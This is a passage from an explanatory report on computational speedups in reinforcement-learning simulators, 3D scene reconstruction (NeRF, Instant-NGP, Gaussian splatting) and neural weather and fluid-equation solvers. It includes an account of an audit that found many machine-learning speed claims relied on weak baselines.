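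Even code that already runs on the graphics chip may have room for improvement. Craftax, a survival game written in JAX, was already 250 times faster than the game it imitates. *craftax.cu autocuda results* (brycelelbach, 2026) reports that Craftax runs at about 300,000 steps per second on an RTX 3090, while a version written directly in NVIDIA's programming language reaches 1.4 million on the same card.

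The largest recent gain is for Pokémon battles, where training became 22,000x faster, going from 681 steps per second to 15.2 million. The baseline was weak because Pokémon Showdown is a web server for human players. It could produce 21,000 steps per second, but the messages between server and training program slowed it to 681. Up to 31x of the gain was therefore available without a graphics chip. The biggest change is in the price of such a rewrite. These conversions used to take specialists months, but a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, wrote all of Karten and colleagues' code for between 5 cents and about $6 per world. The team checked the results by training agents in one version of each world and testing them in the other.

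More steps per second do not bring a proportional gain in learning, because with more copies the training program collects more steps before each update of the network, and the agent usually learns less from each step. Beukman, Khetarpal and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments*, confirmed this trade-off but also found that agents trained with more copies can keep improving for longer. In a game of varied physics puzzles, agents trained with about 2,000 copies stopped improving before 10 billion steps, while agents trained with more than a million copies on 128 graphics chips were still improving at a trillion steps.

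### Learning from less experience

Other research tries to improve sample efficiency, so that an agent needs fewer steps to learn. The usual reference point is DQN, an early agent that learned Atari games from the picture on the screen. It trained on 200 million frames per game, or about 39 days of continuous play. *EfficientZero*, the agent in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021), trained on two hours of play, a 500th as much.

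On a scale where a human player scores 1, EfficientZero had a mean of 1.90 and a median of 1.16 over 26 games. DQN had a higher mean, 2.20, but a lower median, 0.96, so the two are roughly level. Later agents have scored higher with the same two hours of play.

Part of the 500x reflects how people had used DQN. *Importance of using appropriate baselines for evaluation of data-efficiency* (2020) reports that in some games, including Pong, a simple change to DQN-type agents gave the same results with 5–10% of the usual data, a 10- to 20-fold reduction.

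EfficientZero is 500x more sample-efficient than DQN, but it uses far more compute per step. Before each move, it searches possible continuations with a learned model of the game, so it runs its network many times where DQN runs it once. It also trains more heavily on each frame. Its gain in compute efficiency could therefore be much smaller than 500x, or even below 1x.

Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how long it takes to gather experience. On a real robot that works at the speed of the Atari games, EfficientZero would save 39 days of practice. In a simulator that produces a million frames per second, 200 million frames take 200 seconds, so it would save at most a little over three minutes. Training in a fast simulator makes the opposite exchange, using vast amounts of experience because it takes so little time to generate.

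### Where the gain does not carry over

Some simulated worlds are hard to convert to array code. Karten and colleagues list those that call other services over a network, include physical hardware, or need unpredictable amounts of memory. A program with a long chain of dependent operations also gains little from conversion. When they rewrote a Game Boy emulator, which has to reproduce the console's instructions in order, they kept it on the CPU, and training became only 1.5 times faster on the same 32 cores.

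A large network also limits how much a faster simulator can speed up training. Karten and colleagues found that with a network of 200 million parameters, their fast single-agent simulators took up at most 4% of training time, so even an infinitely fast simulator would speed up training by at most about 4%.

Even a fairly small language model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, uses about 3 billion parameters for each piece of text it writes, or 1,500 times as many as a 2-million-parameter game agent uses for a whole action. A language-model agent may write thousands of pieces of text before it acts, and its environment is often a website or codebase that nobody could express as arrays. Developers speed up reinforcement learning for these models by making the model itself run faster. LMSYS's *Towards Blackwell-Native 8-bit and 4-bit RL* (2026) did this for Qwen3-30B-A3B on eight NVIDIA B200 chips by storing numbers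 in fewer bits. The model generated its practice answers faster, and its rewards rose along almost the same curve as with more bits.

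## Reconstructing 3D scenes from photographs

Researchers cut the training time for 3D reconstruction several thousandfold in under two years by avoiding computation that had no effect on the picture, which had been most of the work. The largest speedups in reinforcement learning came from keeping chips busy, but in 3D reconstruction the chips were already fairly busy.

The task is to use a few dozen photographs of a scene to produce the view from a new position. A separate program first works out where each camera stood. To score a method, researchers hold back some photographs, often one in eight, and compare them with the pictures the method produces from the same positions. The usual score is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels (dB). A gain of 10 dB cuts the squared error to a tenth, and a gain of 1 dB cuts it by about 20%.

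### A network that stores one scene

Mildenhall, Srinivasan and colleagues (2020), in *NeRF*, stored each scene in a small neural network, which they named a neural radiance field (NeRF). The network takes a point in space and a viewing direction, and returns a colour and a density. To colour one pixel, the program follows a ray from the camera through that pixel, queries the network at points along the ray, and blends the results:

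C = T₁α₁c₁ + T₂α₂c₂ + T₃α₃c₃ + …

Here cᵢ is the colour at point i, αᵢ is the share of light that the point blocks (which depends on its density), and Tᵢ = (1 − α₁)(1 − α₂)…(1 − αᵢ₋₁) is the share that gets past the points in front of it. During training, the method computes the colours of randomly chosen pixels in this way and adjusts the network to reduce the difference from the photographs.

Each ray takes 256 queries. One network samples 64 evenly spread points, and a second samples 192, most of them where the first network's output indicates something solid. At one ray per pixel, a picture of 800 by 800 pixels takes 164 million queries, which run in about 30 seconds on one NVIDIA V100. Training took one to two days per scene on the same chip.

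The two networks take up 5 MB, which at four bytes per parameter is about 600,000 parameters each. A query then takes about 1.2 million operations, and a picture about 200 trillion. Finishing a picture in 30 seconds means 6.5 trillion operations per second, roughly 40% of the V100's peak for 32-bit numbers. That is respectable utilisation, but most of the queries were wasted on points along the ray that lie in empty air or behind a solid surface.

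### How Instant-NGP works

Each NeRF query uses every parameter of a network. Müller, Evans and colleagues (2022), in *Instant Neural Graphics Primitives with a Multiresolution Hash Encoding*, moved most of the information about the scene into tables, so each query reads only a few entries. Their program, Instant-NGP, handles a query as follows.

1. It lays 16 grids over the scene, from a coarse one with 16 cells per side to a fine one with 2,048 or more, and finds the cell of each grid that contains the point.
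2. It looks up two trainable numbers for each of the cell's eight corners. A coarse grid has a table entry for every corner. A fine grid has billions of corners, so the program uses a hash function, a formula that scrambles a corner's coordinates into a position in a much smaller table.
3. It averages the corners' numbers, giving more weight to nearer corners. This yields two numbers per grid, or 32 in all.
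4. A tiny network, with layers of 64 units where NeRF had 256, turns the 32 numbers and the viewing direction into a density and a colour.

Because the tables are small, many corners share an entry, and the program does nothing to prevent this. When two corners share one, training averages their adjustments. A corner on a visible surface affects the picture far more than one in empty air, so the entry mostly fits the surface. Surfaces also take up little of the space: in one test scene, only 2.6% of the cells in a 128×128×128 grid touched one. Two points seldom share entries in all 16 grids, so the network can usually still distinguish them.

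Instant-NGP also keeps a rough map of which parts of the scene are empty. It skips those parts and stops following a ray once something solid blocks it, which leaves between 3 and 26 queries per ray. Müller and colleagues fused the steps of the network into a single program that runs on the chip, which they found was about 10 times faster than a simple Python version.

### Where the training speedup came from

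On eight computer-generated scenes, NeRF averaged 31.0 dB after one to two days of training. On an RTX 3090, Instant-NGP averaged 29.3 dB after 5 seconds, 31.4 after 15 seconds and 33.2 after 5 minutes. It therefore reached NeRF's average 5,800 to 11,500 times faster. But on a scene of shiny balls, Instant-NGP was still slightly behind after a minute, perhaps because its tiny network is worse at reflections, and was ahead after five minutes.

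Müller and colleagues also ran NeRF's large network inside their program, keeping the program's map of empty space. This hybrid reached 30.1 dB in 5 minutes, 290 to 580 times faster than NeRF but 1 dB below NeRF's score. The tables and the tiny network account for the rest of the speedup, about 20x by this comparison and 20x to 60x by the team's own estimate.

In the published settings, NeRF trained for 100,000 to 300,000 rounds of about a million queries each. The hybrid trained for about 10,000 rounds of 262,000 queries each, so it made 40 to 120 times fewer queries in total. It followed about as many rays as NeRF but queried only 2.5 to 9 points on each.

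| Source of the gain | Training time |
|---|---|
| Fewer points queried on each ray | 40–120x |
| Newer chip and better code, per query | 5–7x |
| Tables and tiny network: fewer rounds | 4x |
| Tables and tiny network: cheaper rounds | 5x |
| All together | 5,800–11,500x |

The low end of the first range goes with the high end of the second. Müller and colleagues did not isolate the effect of skipping empty space, so the first row is an estimate from their settings. The last two gains also depend on the fused code. A tiny network does so little arithmetic that launching steps and moving data would otherwise take up most of its time. Without the tenfold gain from fusing, much of the 20x gain would probably disappear.

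Most of the gain came from using fewer operations to produce the same picture. Both methods learned from the same photographs, so none of the gain came from better data.

### Drawing the scene without a network

Instant-NGP could draw some scenes at 60 frames per second, but large outdoor and indoor scenes at only about 10. *3D Gaussian Splatting for Real-Time Radiance Field Rendering* (Kerbl, Kopanas and colleagues, 2023) reached real-time speed on such scenes by dropping the neural network. It represented the scene as one to five million Gaussians, soft ellipsoids that fade towards the edge. Each has a position, shape, opacity and a colour that varies with the viewing direction.

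To draw a picture, the program projects the ellipsoids onto the screen, which it divides into tiles of 16 by 16 pixels. It lists the ellipsoids that overlap each tile and sorts them by distance. For each pixel, it then blends the ellipsoids on the tile's list from front to back, using NeRF's formula, and stops when the pixel is opaque. Empty space takes no computation because it contains no ellipsoids.

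Training starts from a sparse cloud of points, a by-product of working out the camera positions. In each of 30,000 rounds, the program draws the scene from the viewpoint of one photograph and adjusts the ellipsoids to reduce the difference between the drawing and the photograph. At intervals it copies small ellipsoids where the scene lacks detail, splits large ones that cover too much, and deletes those that have become transparent.

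Kerbl and colleagues compared the method with Instant-NGP and with Mip-NeRF 360, the NeRF-based method that produced the best images at the time. These are their averages for the scenes published with Mip-NeRF 360.

| Method | PSNR | Training | Frames per second | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mip-NeRF 360 | 27.7 dB | 48 hours | 0.06 | 8.6 MB |
| Instant-NGP, larger version | 25.6 dB | 7.5 minutes | 9.4 | 48 MB |
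| Splatting, 7,000 rounds | 25.6 dB | 6.4 minutes | 160 | 523 MB |
| Splatting, 30,000 rounds | 27.2 dB | 41.6 minutes | 134 | 734 MB |

Compared with Mip-NeRF 360, full splatting trained 69 times faster and displayed scenes about 2,200 times faster. Its PSNR was half a decibel lower, but it did better on two other measures of picture quality. On two other collections, where its PSNR was at least as high, it trained 80 and 107 times faster and displayed scenes about 1,500 and 1,100 times faster. Compared with Instant-NGP at equal PSNR, splatting trained barely faster but displayed scenes 17 times faster.

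The training gain comes from the representation and the code written for it, not from newer hardware. Mip-NeRF 360 trained on A100s, which are faster than the A6000 that Kerbl and colleagues used for splatting. But the splatted scenes take up 85 times as much storage as Mip-NeRF 360's networks, because splatting looks up stored values where Mip-NeRF 360 computes them.

The gain in display speed over the original NeRF is even larger. Splatting drew the computer-generated scenes at 180 to 300 frames per second, while NeRF took 30 seconds per frame. This is a gain of 5,400x to 9,000x, which includes the effect of a newer chip. *RadSplat* (2024) later reported more than 900 frames per second on complex scenes.

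### Faster splatting since 2023

The first splatting program was far from efficient. Kerbl and colleagues noted that it spent about 80% of its training time in Python code. In *Faster-GS*, Hahlbohm, Franke and colleagues (2026) used better code to make training 4.1 times faster on the Mip-NeRF 360 scenes and 5.2 times faster on a pair of indoor scenes. They used an RTX 4090 and kept the number of ellipsoids and the picture quality the same.

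The largest single change was to how the program adjusts the ellipsoids. The old version gave each pixel its own thread, and threads adjusting the same ellipsoid had to wait for one another. The new version gives each ellipsoid a thread, which can cut these conflicts by a factor of 256, the number of pixels in a tile. On the indoor scenes, this change alone gave a 1.65x gain, and a faster routine for updating parameters gave 1.19x. The gains from all the changes, measured one at a time, multiply to only about 2.3x, but the changes together gave 4.6x over the team's own starting version.

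Gundlach and colleagues found the opposite for language models, where the combined gain was smaller than the product of the individual gains. The splatting changes remove separate parts of the running time, so a part that takes up 40% of the original time is a much larger share of what remains after the other parts are removed.

Hahlbohm and colleagues also isolated the effect of newer chips. The original program took 23 minutes 46 seconds on an RTX 3090 and 13 minutes 5 seconds on an RTX 5090, two generations later, a gain of 1.8x. If moving from the V100 to the RTX 3090 gave about the same gain, hardware contributed only around 2x of Instant-NGP's total gain of several thousand times.

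Other teams reduced the number of ellipsoids. *FastGS* (Ren, Wen and colleagues, 2025) kept only those that improve the picture from several viewpoints, and reported a gain of 15.45x over original splatting on the indoor scenes. *SprintGS* (Watanabe and Konno, 2026) reran both programs on an RTX 3090 Ti and found a gain of 10.6x.

Watanabe and Konno's own program, which builds on FastGS, trains a scene in 80 seconds on average, 17.5x faster than the 1,403 seconds original splatting takes on the same chip. It uses about an eighth as many ellipsoids and scores slightly better on PSNR, but worse on LPIPS, which is designed to track how similar two images look to people. A larger version takes 156 seconds and beats original splatting on every measure, so the gain without any loss of quality is 9x.

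Some redundancy remains. *Accelerating 3D Gaussian Splatting Training through Selective Freezing and Computation Caching* (2026) reports that a program can stop updating up to 90% of the ellipsoids during training with negligible loss of quality. But the remaining savings increasingly come from many small improvements. Comparing the drawn picture with the photograph took 4% of the time in original splatting and 23% in FastGS, because the time this takes depends on the number of pixels and doesn't fall with the number of ellipsoids. Watanabe and Konno made eight changes, and undoing any one of them lengthens training by only 2% to 31%.

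### Networks that skip training on the scene

Other methods avoid training on each scene. A large model trained once on many scenes can output the ellipsoids for a new one in a single pass (*AA-Splat*, 2026). *WildSplatter* (2026) traces these models from pixelSplat, which needed known camera positions, to later ones that don't. *GrapeSplat* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that works from 4 to 64 photographs with unknown camera positions. It also replaces the step of locating the cameras, which the training times above don't include.

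Single-pass models do not yet produce pictures as good as those from training on each scene. Jeong, Min and colleagues (2026) write in *ViewSplat* that "a fundamental fidelity gap remains". Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found in *GradSplat* that training on the same photographs afterwards still improves the output substantially, and that nearly all of the improvement comes from correcting the ellipsoids' shapes. Their model makes such corrections within its single pass. As long as the quality is lower, part of the speedup comes from doing an easier task. A full comparison would also have to include the computation used to train the model, divided among all the scenes it processes.

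### A baseline that was still new

Progress has slowed sharply. Between NeRF in March 2020 and Instant-NGP in January 2022, training time fell by a factor of more than 100 a year. From August 2023 to November 2026, splatting on a fixed chip became 9 to 17.5 times faster, or 2.0x to 2.4x a year. That is still faster than the 1.7x a year that Hernandez and Brown's figures imply for image recognition, and it brought the total gain on the hardest scenes to about a thousandfold. Mip-NeRF 360 needed 48 hours of chip time, while the larger version of SprintGS needs 181 seconds on the same scenes, about 950 times less, and achieves a higher PSNR.

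The early gains were so large because NeRF was new. Mildenhall and colleagues wanted better pictures and accepted a much slower program to get them, and they wrote that much work remained on making their method efficient. An earlier method, Local Light Field Fusion, could process a small set of photographs in under 10 minutes, but it scored 24.9 dB on the computer-generated scenes where NeRF scored 31.0. Instant-NGP, at 15 seconds, is at most 40 times faster than Local Light Field Fusion and produces far better pictures.

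Several of the techniques that removed the waste were already old. Instant-NGP's hash function dates from 2003, and the mathematics for projecting Gaussians onto a screen from 2001. Earlier methods also avoided work on empty space. Mildenhall and colleagues drew on a 1990 rendering paper to concentrate NeRF's queries where they matter. Neural Sparse Voxel Fields, also from 2020, queried its network only in occupied parts of the scene but still took hours to train. Instant-NGP combined skipping empty space with its tables and fused code. The thousandfold gain therefore shows how inefficient a first version can be, but it is weak evidence about software that many people have spent years tuning.

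Splatting also gained from better code, but by less. Its first version already used fast code for drawing, so improving the code for the rest of the program made it only another 4x to 5x faster with the same ellipsoids on the same chip.

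## Neural networks in place of weather models and equation solvers

Weather forecasting is a harder test than 3D reconstruction, because weather services had been improving their physics-based models for about half a century when neural networks began to match them, around 2022. The European and US forecasting centres now run networks that forecast about as well as the physics-based models, or better, using between a thousandth and a tenth of the energy or computing. Researchers have claimed equally large gains for networks that solve simpler equations of fluid flow. When two physicists rechecked ten of these claims, the gains shrank to less than tenfold or turned into losses.

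### How a conventional forecast works

A forecast starts from an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere, called an analysis. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) makes its analysis by combining a recent short-range forecast with observations from satellites, weather stations and aircraft (ECMWF, *From observations to forecasts*, 2026). It uses about 60 million observations (ECMWF, 2025). The analysis gives temperature, wind, humidity and pressure at every point of a grid that covers the globe.

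The forecasting model then moves this state forward in short time steps. It uses equations for the motion of air, heat and moisture to calculate how fast each value is changing, given the values at that point and its neighbours. It multiplies each rate by the length of the step, adds the result to the current value, and repeats from the new state. The model has to use approximate formulas for clouds and other features smaller than a grid cell.

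In the simplest numerical schemes, air can't cross more than about one grid cell per time step, or small errors grow until they swamp the forecast. ECMWF's physics-based model, the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS), has cells 9 km wide, which a jet-stream wind of 100 metres per second crosses in 90 seconds. The IFS uses a scheme that allows steps of several minutes, but a 10-day forecast still takes about 2,000 of them, and no step can start until the previous one has finished. Because narrower cells need shorter steps, halving the cell width quadruples the number of columns of air and doubles the number of steps, which makes eight times the work.

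### Learning a six-hour step

ECMWF's neural network, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), replaces these short steps with steps of six hours. In *AIFS*, Lang, Alexe and colleagues (2024) describe training it mainly on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that ECMWF made by running one version of its physics-based system over decades of old observations.

1. The network receives the state of the atmosphere at one moment and six hours earlier, and predicts the state six hours later. Training adjusts its parameters to reduce the squared error, using weather from 1979 to 2020.
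2. The network then forecasts from its own predictions, for up to 12 steps in a row, and training reduces the error over the whole sequence. This teaches it to cope with its own mistakes.
3. Training continues on ECMWF's operational analyses from 2019 and 2020, so that the network gets used to the data it will start from in service.

The whole process took about a week on 64 A100 chips. A 10-day forecast takes 40 steps of six hours each. In each step, the network condenses values from 542,080 grid points onto 40,320, works on those, and expands the result to the full grid. It can take such long steps because it has learned from four decades of weather what usually follows a given state after six hours, so it doesn't have to extrapolate a rate of change.

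AIFS produces a 10-day forecast in two and a half minutes on one A100. For the IFS, *A Station-Based Evaluation of Machine Learning-based Weather Forecasting Models in Northern Norway* (2026) quotes about 30 minutes on 128 nodes of a supercomputer. AIFS is therefore about 12 times faster and uses about 1,500 times fewer machine-hours, counting the A100 and each node as one machine.

### The operational record

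GraphCast, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, was one of the first networks to match the IFS. *Energy-Aware Earth System Science* (Colfescu, Bracco and colleagues, 2026) shows that GraphCast and three other networks matched or beat the IFS on a standard test, forecasting the pressure pattern about 5.5 km above the ground five days ahead. ECMWF ran GraphCast and other outside models as an experiment, then switched them all off in May 2026 when it upgraded AIFS.

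AIFS went into full service as a single forecast in February 2025 and as an ensemble in July 2025. The ensemble is a set of 51 slightly different forecasts that shows the range of possible weather. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) followed in December 2025 with a single forecast, AIGFS, and an ensemble, AIGEFS. The table compares each network with the same agency's physics-based model.

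| Network | Accuracy | Resources per forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AIFS, single | up to 20% better on many measures | about 1/1,000 of the energy |
| AIFS, ensemble | up to 20% better on many measures | about 1/1,000 of the energy, over 10x faster |
| AIGFS, single | better on large-scale weather and tropical cyclone tracks | 0.3% of the computing |
| AIGEFS, ensemble | useful 18 to 24 hours further ahead | 9% of the computing |

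The figures for the AIFS ensemble come from ECMWF (2025). *NOAA's new AI weather system promises faster forecasts with less computing power*, by Jacobs, gives those for AIGFS, which takes about 40 minutes to forecast 16 days. The 9% figure for AIGEFS comes from Unofficial Networks (2025). NOAA's gains are therefore about 330x for the single forecast and only 11x for the ensemble.

The energy figures are less certain than they appear. Colfescu and colleagues compared six weather systems and found no published measurements of the energy any of them uses to make a forecast, so they estimated it from running times and hardware. Their estimate for GraphCast is about 0.0011 kWh per five-day forecast, which they trust only to within a factor of ten.

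Both agencies have kept developing their networks. The second version of the AIFS ensemble, from May 2026, also forecasts ocean waves. *AIFS-SUBS* (Snell, 2026) describes experimental forecasts up to six weeks ahead.

### What the networks lose

Training on squared error blurs a forecast. If a storm is equally likely to hit either of two towns, the forecast with the lowest expected squared error puts a storm of half the strength over each. Lang and colleagues found this smoothing in the first AIFS, where small features faded as the forecast went further ahead. The network placed tropical cyclones more accurately than the IFS but made them too weak, partly because they are also too weak in the data it learned from.

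The AIFS ensemble reduces the blurring with a different training score, which compares a set of forecasts with what happened and rewards a realistic spread. But its grid, with cells about 31 km wide, is still coarser than the IFS's. In April 2025, Storm Hans dropped up to 446 mm of rain in 24 hours on parts of the southern Alps. Lang and Magnusson, in *AIFS ENS becomes operational*, report that both ensembles gave early warning of an extreme event but predicted too little rain, and that the network underestimated it by more. They think the coarser grid is a likely reason. In a French heatwave two weeks later, the network was closer to the observed temperatures than the physics-based ensemble. But it was worse at wind near the ground and at temperatures high in the atmosphere, and it produced traces of rain in deserts.

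The networks also depend on the models they compete with. AIFS was trained on data from ECMWF's physics-based system, the IFS, and starts every forecast from an IFS analysis. When ECMWF prepared a new version of the IFS for 2026, the existing AIFS ensemble made worse forecasts from the new analyses, so the centre had to upgrade both on the same day. Daryl Kleist of NOAA told reporters that much of the American networks' skill also comes from training on analyses, which came mainly from the older models.

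ECMWF is trying to remove this dependence with a network that forecasts directly from observations, which it began bringing into real-time use in November 2026. Meanwhile, it is producing ERA6, a successor to ERA5 that will cover more than 75 years. The first parts should appear towards the end of 2027, according to ECMWF's *ERA6 reanalysis is in production* (2026).

### How much of the gain is like for like

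Part of the thousandfold saving comes from the coarser grid. By the rule that work grows with the cube of the resolution, a physics-based model with 31 km cells would need about 40 times less computing than one with 9 km cells. Measurements in *ACE2* (2024), which describes a network that imitates a US climate model, imply a somewhat smaller factor. The network used 700 times less energy than the physics-based model on the same grid, but only 25 times less than a version of that model with cells four times as wide. Widening the cells fourfold therefore cut the physics-based model's energy use by a factor of 28. At that rate, going from 9 km to 31 km would cut it by a factor of about 20.

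If the IFS ran on the AIFS grid, the thousandfold saving would therefore fall to roughly 25x to 50x, though the 700x for ACE2 shows how much the ratio varies between systems. But a coarser IFS would also be less accurate, and AIFS already beats the 9 km version on most measures of large-scale weather. So 1,000x is a fair figure for forecasting where high-pressure areas will be next week. It is less fair for forecasting how much rain will fall in one Alpine valley, because AIFS does an easier job by using a coarser grid.

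Another part of the difference comes from hardware, since AIFS runs on a graphics chip while many physics-based models run on ordinary processors. Colfescu and colleagues cite a version of ICON, a physics-based model, that runs 5.5 times faster on graphics chips than on ordinary processors, using the same numerical method on both.

### The Fourier neural operator

Weather models belong to a much larger class of programs that solve partial differential equations. These equations relate how a quantity changes over time to how it varies in space, and engineers use them for air flow, heat, sound and much else. A conventional solver works out one case at a time. A neural operator is a network that learns to map a whole class of inputs, such as the swirls in a fluid now, to their solutions, such as the swirls some time later. Once trained, it handles a new case in a single pass.

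The best-known example comes from Li, Kovachki and colleagues (2020), in *Fourier Neural Operator for Parametric Partial Differential Equations*. Their network has four layers, and each transforms a field of values v as follows:

v′ = σ(Wv + F⁻¹(R · Fv))

F is the Fourier transform, which rewrites the field as a sum of waves of different lengths. The layer keeps only the longest waves, typically 12 in each direction, and multiplies their strengths by learned numbers R. F⁻¹ turns the waves back into a field. Wv is a simple learned transformation at each point, which preserves local detail. The function σ is fixed and nonlinear, and without it the four layers could represent only linear relations.

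Each wave stretches across the whole region, so a single layer can connect distant points. The usual image-recognition layer combines only nearby points and would have to be repeated many times to do the same. *Physics-Informed Neural Networks and Neural Operators for Parametric PDEs* (2025) notes that the transform takes on the order of N log N operations for N points, compared with N² for connecting every point to every other directly.

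Li and colleagues wrote that their network was "up to three orders of magnitude faster" than traditional solvers. On a 256 × 256 grid, it predicted a two-dimensional flow in 0.005 seconds, while the conventional solver took 2.2 seconds, 440 times as long. The network's error was below 1% for a thick fluid and 8% for a thinner, more turbulent one.

In 2.2 seconds, the solver achieved far more accuracy than that. Li and colleagues used it to generate their reference solutions on the 256 × 256 grid, then reduced them to 64 × 64. A solver of this type needs about n³ log n operations for an n × n grid, so running it at 64 × 64 from the start would have taken about 1/85 as many. If the time fell in proportion, it would have been 0.026 seconds, only five times as long as the network took.

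### The audit of 2024

In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, the plasma physicists McGreivy and Hakim (2024) checked how common this problem was. They searched the publications since 2016 of researchers in the field, a list that grew to 258 people, and all papers that cited either of two well-known works. They shortlisted 358 papers and kept those that used machine learning to solve an equation related to fluid flow and compared its speed, or a proxy for speed such as grid resolution, with that of a conventional solver.

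The review excluded weather and climate, as well as physics-informed neural networks, which usually have to be retrained for each case and are known to be slower than conventional solvers. Of the remaining 82 papers, 76 claimed that their method beat the conventional solver, 4 reported that it did worse, and 2 had similar or mixed results.

McGreivy and Hakim judged the 76 claims by two rules.

- Equal accuracy: the comparison must hold either accuracy or running time equal. Any solver becomes faster on a coarser grid, so without this rule a program could be orders of magnitude faster than itself.
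- An efficient conventional solver: the baseline must be close to the best method for that equation. A poor choice can be slower by orders of magnitude.

They found that 60 of the 76 papers (79%) broke at least one rule. Another 2 may have done so, and 14 passed. When they were unsure, they usually gave the paper the benefit of the doubt. More impressive claims were more likely to have a weak baseline. Three of the papers that passed gave a speedup figure in their headline claim, and those figures were only 2x to 5x.

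McGreivy and Hakim then repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines, mostly from highly cited papers. These are six of them.

| Network and problem | Published gain | With a stronger baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Fourier neural operator, 2D flow | 1,000x faster | 7x faster |
| DeepONet, a substance carried along a line | 24x faster | 10x slower |
| DeepONet trained with the equation, 1D flow | 1,000x faster | 10x slower |
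| Flow solver with learned parts, 2D flow | 80x faster | slightly slower |
| Learned rules for coarse grids, 1D flow | 4–8x fewer grid values | 2–4x fewer |
| Learned solver for Poisson's equation, 2D | 12x faster | 35–500x slower |

The conventional solver won in seven of the ten cases. The Fourier neural operator kept a 7x lead, but it ran on a graphics chip, while the conventional solver ran on a laptop's processor. The conventional solver divided the region into 7 × 7 cells and described the flow in each with eight numbers, or 392 in all. The original baseline had 65,536 grid points.

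The audit also found signs that researchers leave out bad news. In a sample of 232 related papers, 95% of the abstracts mentioned only positive results and none mentioned only negative ones. Of the 76 papers that claimed a gain in efficiency, 80% reported it in the abstract. In a sample of 60 papers on physics-informed networks, the researchers must have known that their method was slower, but only 8% of the abstracts mentioned it.

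### Replies and later tests

McGreivy and Hakim emailed every paper's authors before publishing and received 15 replies, which covered 23 papers. Seven respondents agreed and suggested improvements, two added information, and six disagreed. In response, McGreivy and Hakim changed six of the 76 verdicts and one of the ten repeated comparisons. The team behind the 80x claim had already retested its method with a better conventional solver and found that solver faster than a similar learned one.

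The audit has limits. A paper that breaks one of its rules has made an unfair comparison, but its network could still be faster than the conventional method. The repeated tests also used one- and two-dimensional problems in simple regions, where specialised conventional methods perform best.

A later test fills part of this gap. *Cost-Accuracy Trade-offs* (Huang and Stuart, 2026) compares an improved version of the Fourier neural operator with a well-chosen conventional solver on three problems. Andrew Stuart also co-wrote the Fourier neural operator paper. The comparison does not count the computation used for training, and this omission favours the network.

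For two-dimensional flow, the network was about 10 times faster at equal accuracy on both processors and graphics chips, though it didn't clearly use fewer FLOP. One learned step takes about as much arithmetic as the many short steps it replaces, but a chip can do that arithmetic in parallel, while the short steps must run one after another. For water seeping through rock, the network needed far more FLOP than the conventional solver. It was still slightly faster on processors, and roughly another 10 times faster on a graphics chip, because its large, regular calculations suit the hardware.

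The third problem was predicting the air pressure on the surface of a car. The conventional program has to compute the flow in the whole space around the car repeatedly until the solution settles. With 22 million cells, it took 31 minutes on 256 processor cores and had an error of 12%. The network had about the same error and predicted only the surface pressure, in one pass. This saves arithmetic as well as time, but the user doesn't get the rest of the flow.

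In all three problems, the conventional solver was better when the user needed high accuracy. For water in rock, eight times as much training data only halved the network's error, and larger networks barely helped once the error was near 0.5%. A conventional solver can reach smaller errors with a finer grid. The networks' errors also built up over repeated steps, and the error for some cars was much larger than the average.

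These results are consistent with the 7x that McGreivy and Hakim found, and with the topology-optimisation tests, where a better equation solver also removed much of the networks' advantage. A tenfold gain at moderate accuracy seems realistic for such problems, and much of it comes from better use of the chip.

Weather networks keep a much larger lead, probably because their training data includes corrections from real observations. In the fluid problems, the solver's output on a fine grid counts as the truth, so a network trained on it can at best match its accuracy. A weather model's equations are only approximate, and the IFS makes errors. AIFS learned from analyses that observations had corrected, so it could learn to avoid some of those errors. The IFS is also a strong baseline, since ECMWF has good reason to make it fast and accurate.

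### When the training pays for itself

The speedups so far compare the cost of one run, but someone first has to train the network and often has to produce its training data. McGreivy and Hakim recommend reporting how many runs it takes to recover this outlay. If a conventional run costs t and the network is s times cheaper at equal accuracy, each run saves t − t/s, and the network breaks even after N runs:

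N = (cost of data + cost of training) / (t − t/s)

A weak baseline also makes the number of runs needed to break even look too small. Suppose that the data and training for the Fourier neural operator take 6,000 seconds in all. With the published times, each run saves 2.195 seconds, and the network breaks even after about 2,700 runs. With a fair speedup of 7x, the conventional solver takes 0.035 seconds, each run saves 0.03 seconds, and the network breaks even after 200,000 runs. If the network is no faster than the conventional solver, it never breaks even.

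Once the speedup is large, increasing it hardly changes the break-even point. A network that uses a tenth of the simulator's compute saves 90% of each run, and one that uses a thousandth saves 99.9%, so the second needs only 10% fewer runs to break even. The compute needed to generate the training data matters much more. Huang and Stuart trained their car network on 4,000 simulated cars from a public collection. A company that had to run those simulations itself would need to use the network on more than 4,000 further designs to break even, however fast the network was.

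Weather networks quickly save more energy than their training used because forecasters run them every day and the ERA5 training data already exists. Colfescu and colleagues estimate that training GraphCast took about 2,900 kWh. The 10-day IFS forecast takes 64 node-hours, which is 32 to 64 kWh if a node draws between half a kilowatt and one kilowatt. Running GraphCast uses negligible energy, so it saves as much as its training used after 45 to 90 forecasts, or 11 to 23 days at four forecasts a day. If it instead replaced a physics-based model on its own coarser grid, which would use a twentieth to a fortieth of the IFS's energy, this would take 900 to 3,600 forecasts, or up to two and a half years.

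Ensembles recover their training energy even sooner. *AIFS-CRPS* (2024), which introduced the network behind the AIFS ensemble, reports that training took about seven days on 128 H100 chips. At one kilowatt per chip, including its share of the server, that is about 21,500 kWh. A physics-based ensemble of 51 forecasts would use 1,600 to 3,300 kWh, so the network saves as much energy as its training used within two to three days. ECMWF used the first version for over ten months before replacing it.

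Even so, most of the energy these networks use goes to training. Colfescu and colleagues attribute more than 99% of GraphCast's energy use over a year of four forecasts a day to training. *Energy and carbon footprint considerations for data-driven weather forecasting models* (Rieutord, Mignon and colleagues, 2026) estimates that networks use 21 to 1,273 times less energy than a physics-based model over one year of use, with training included.

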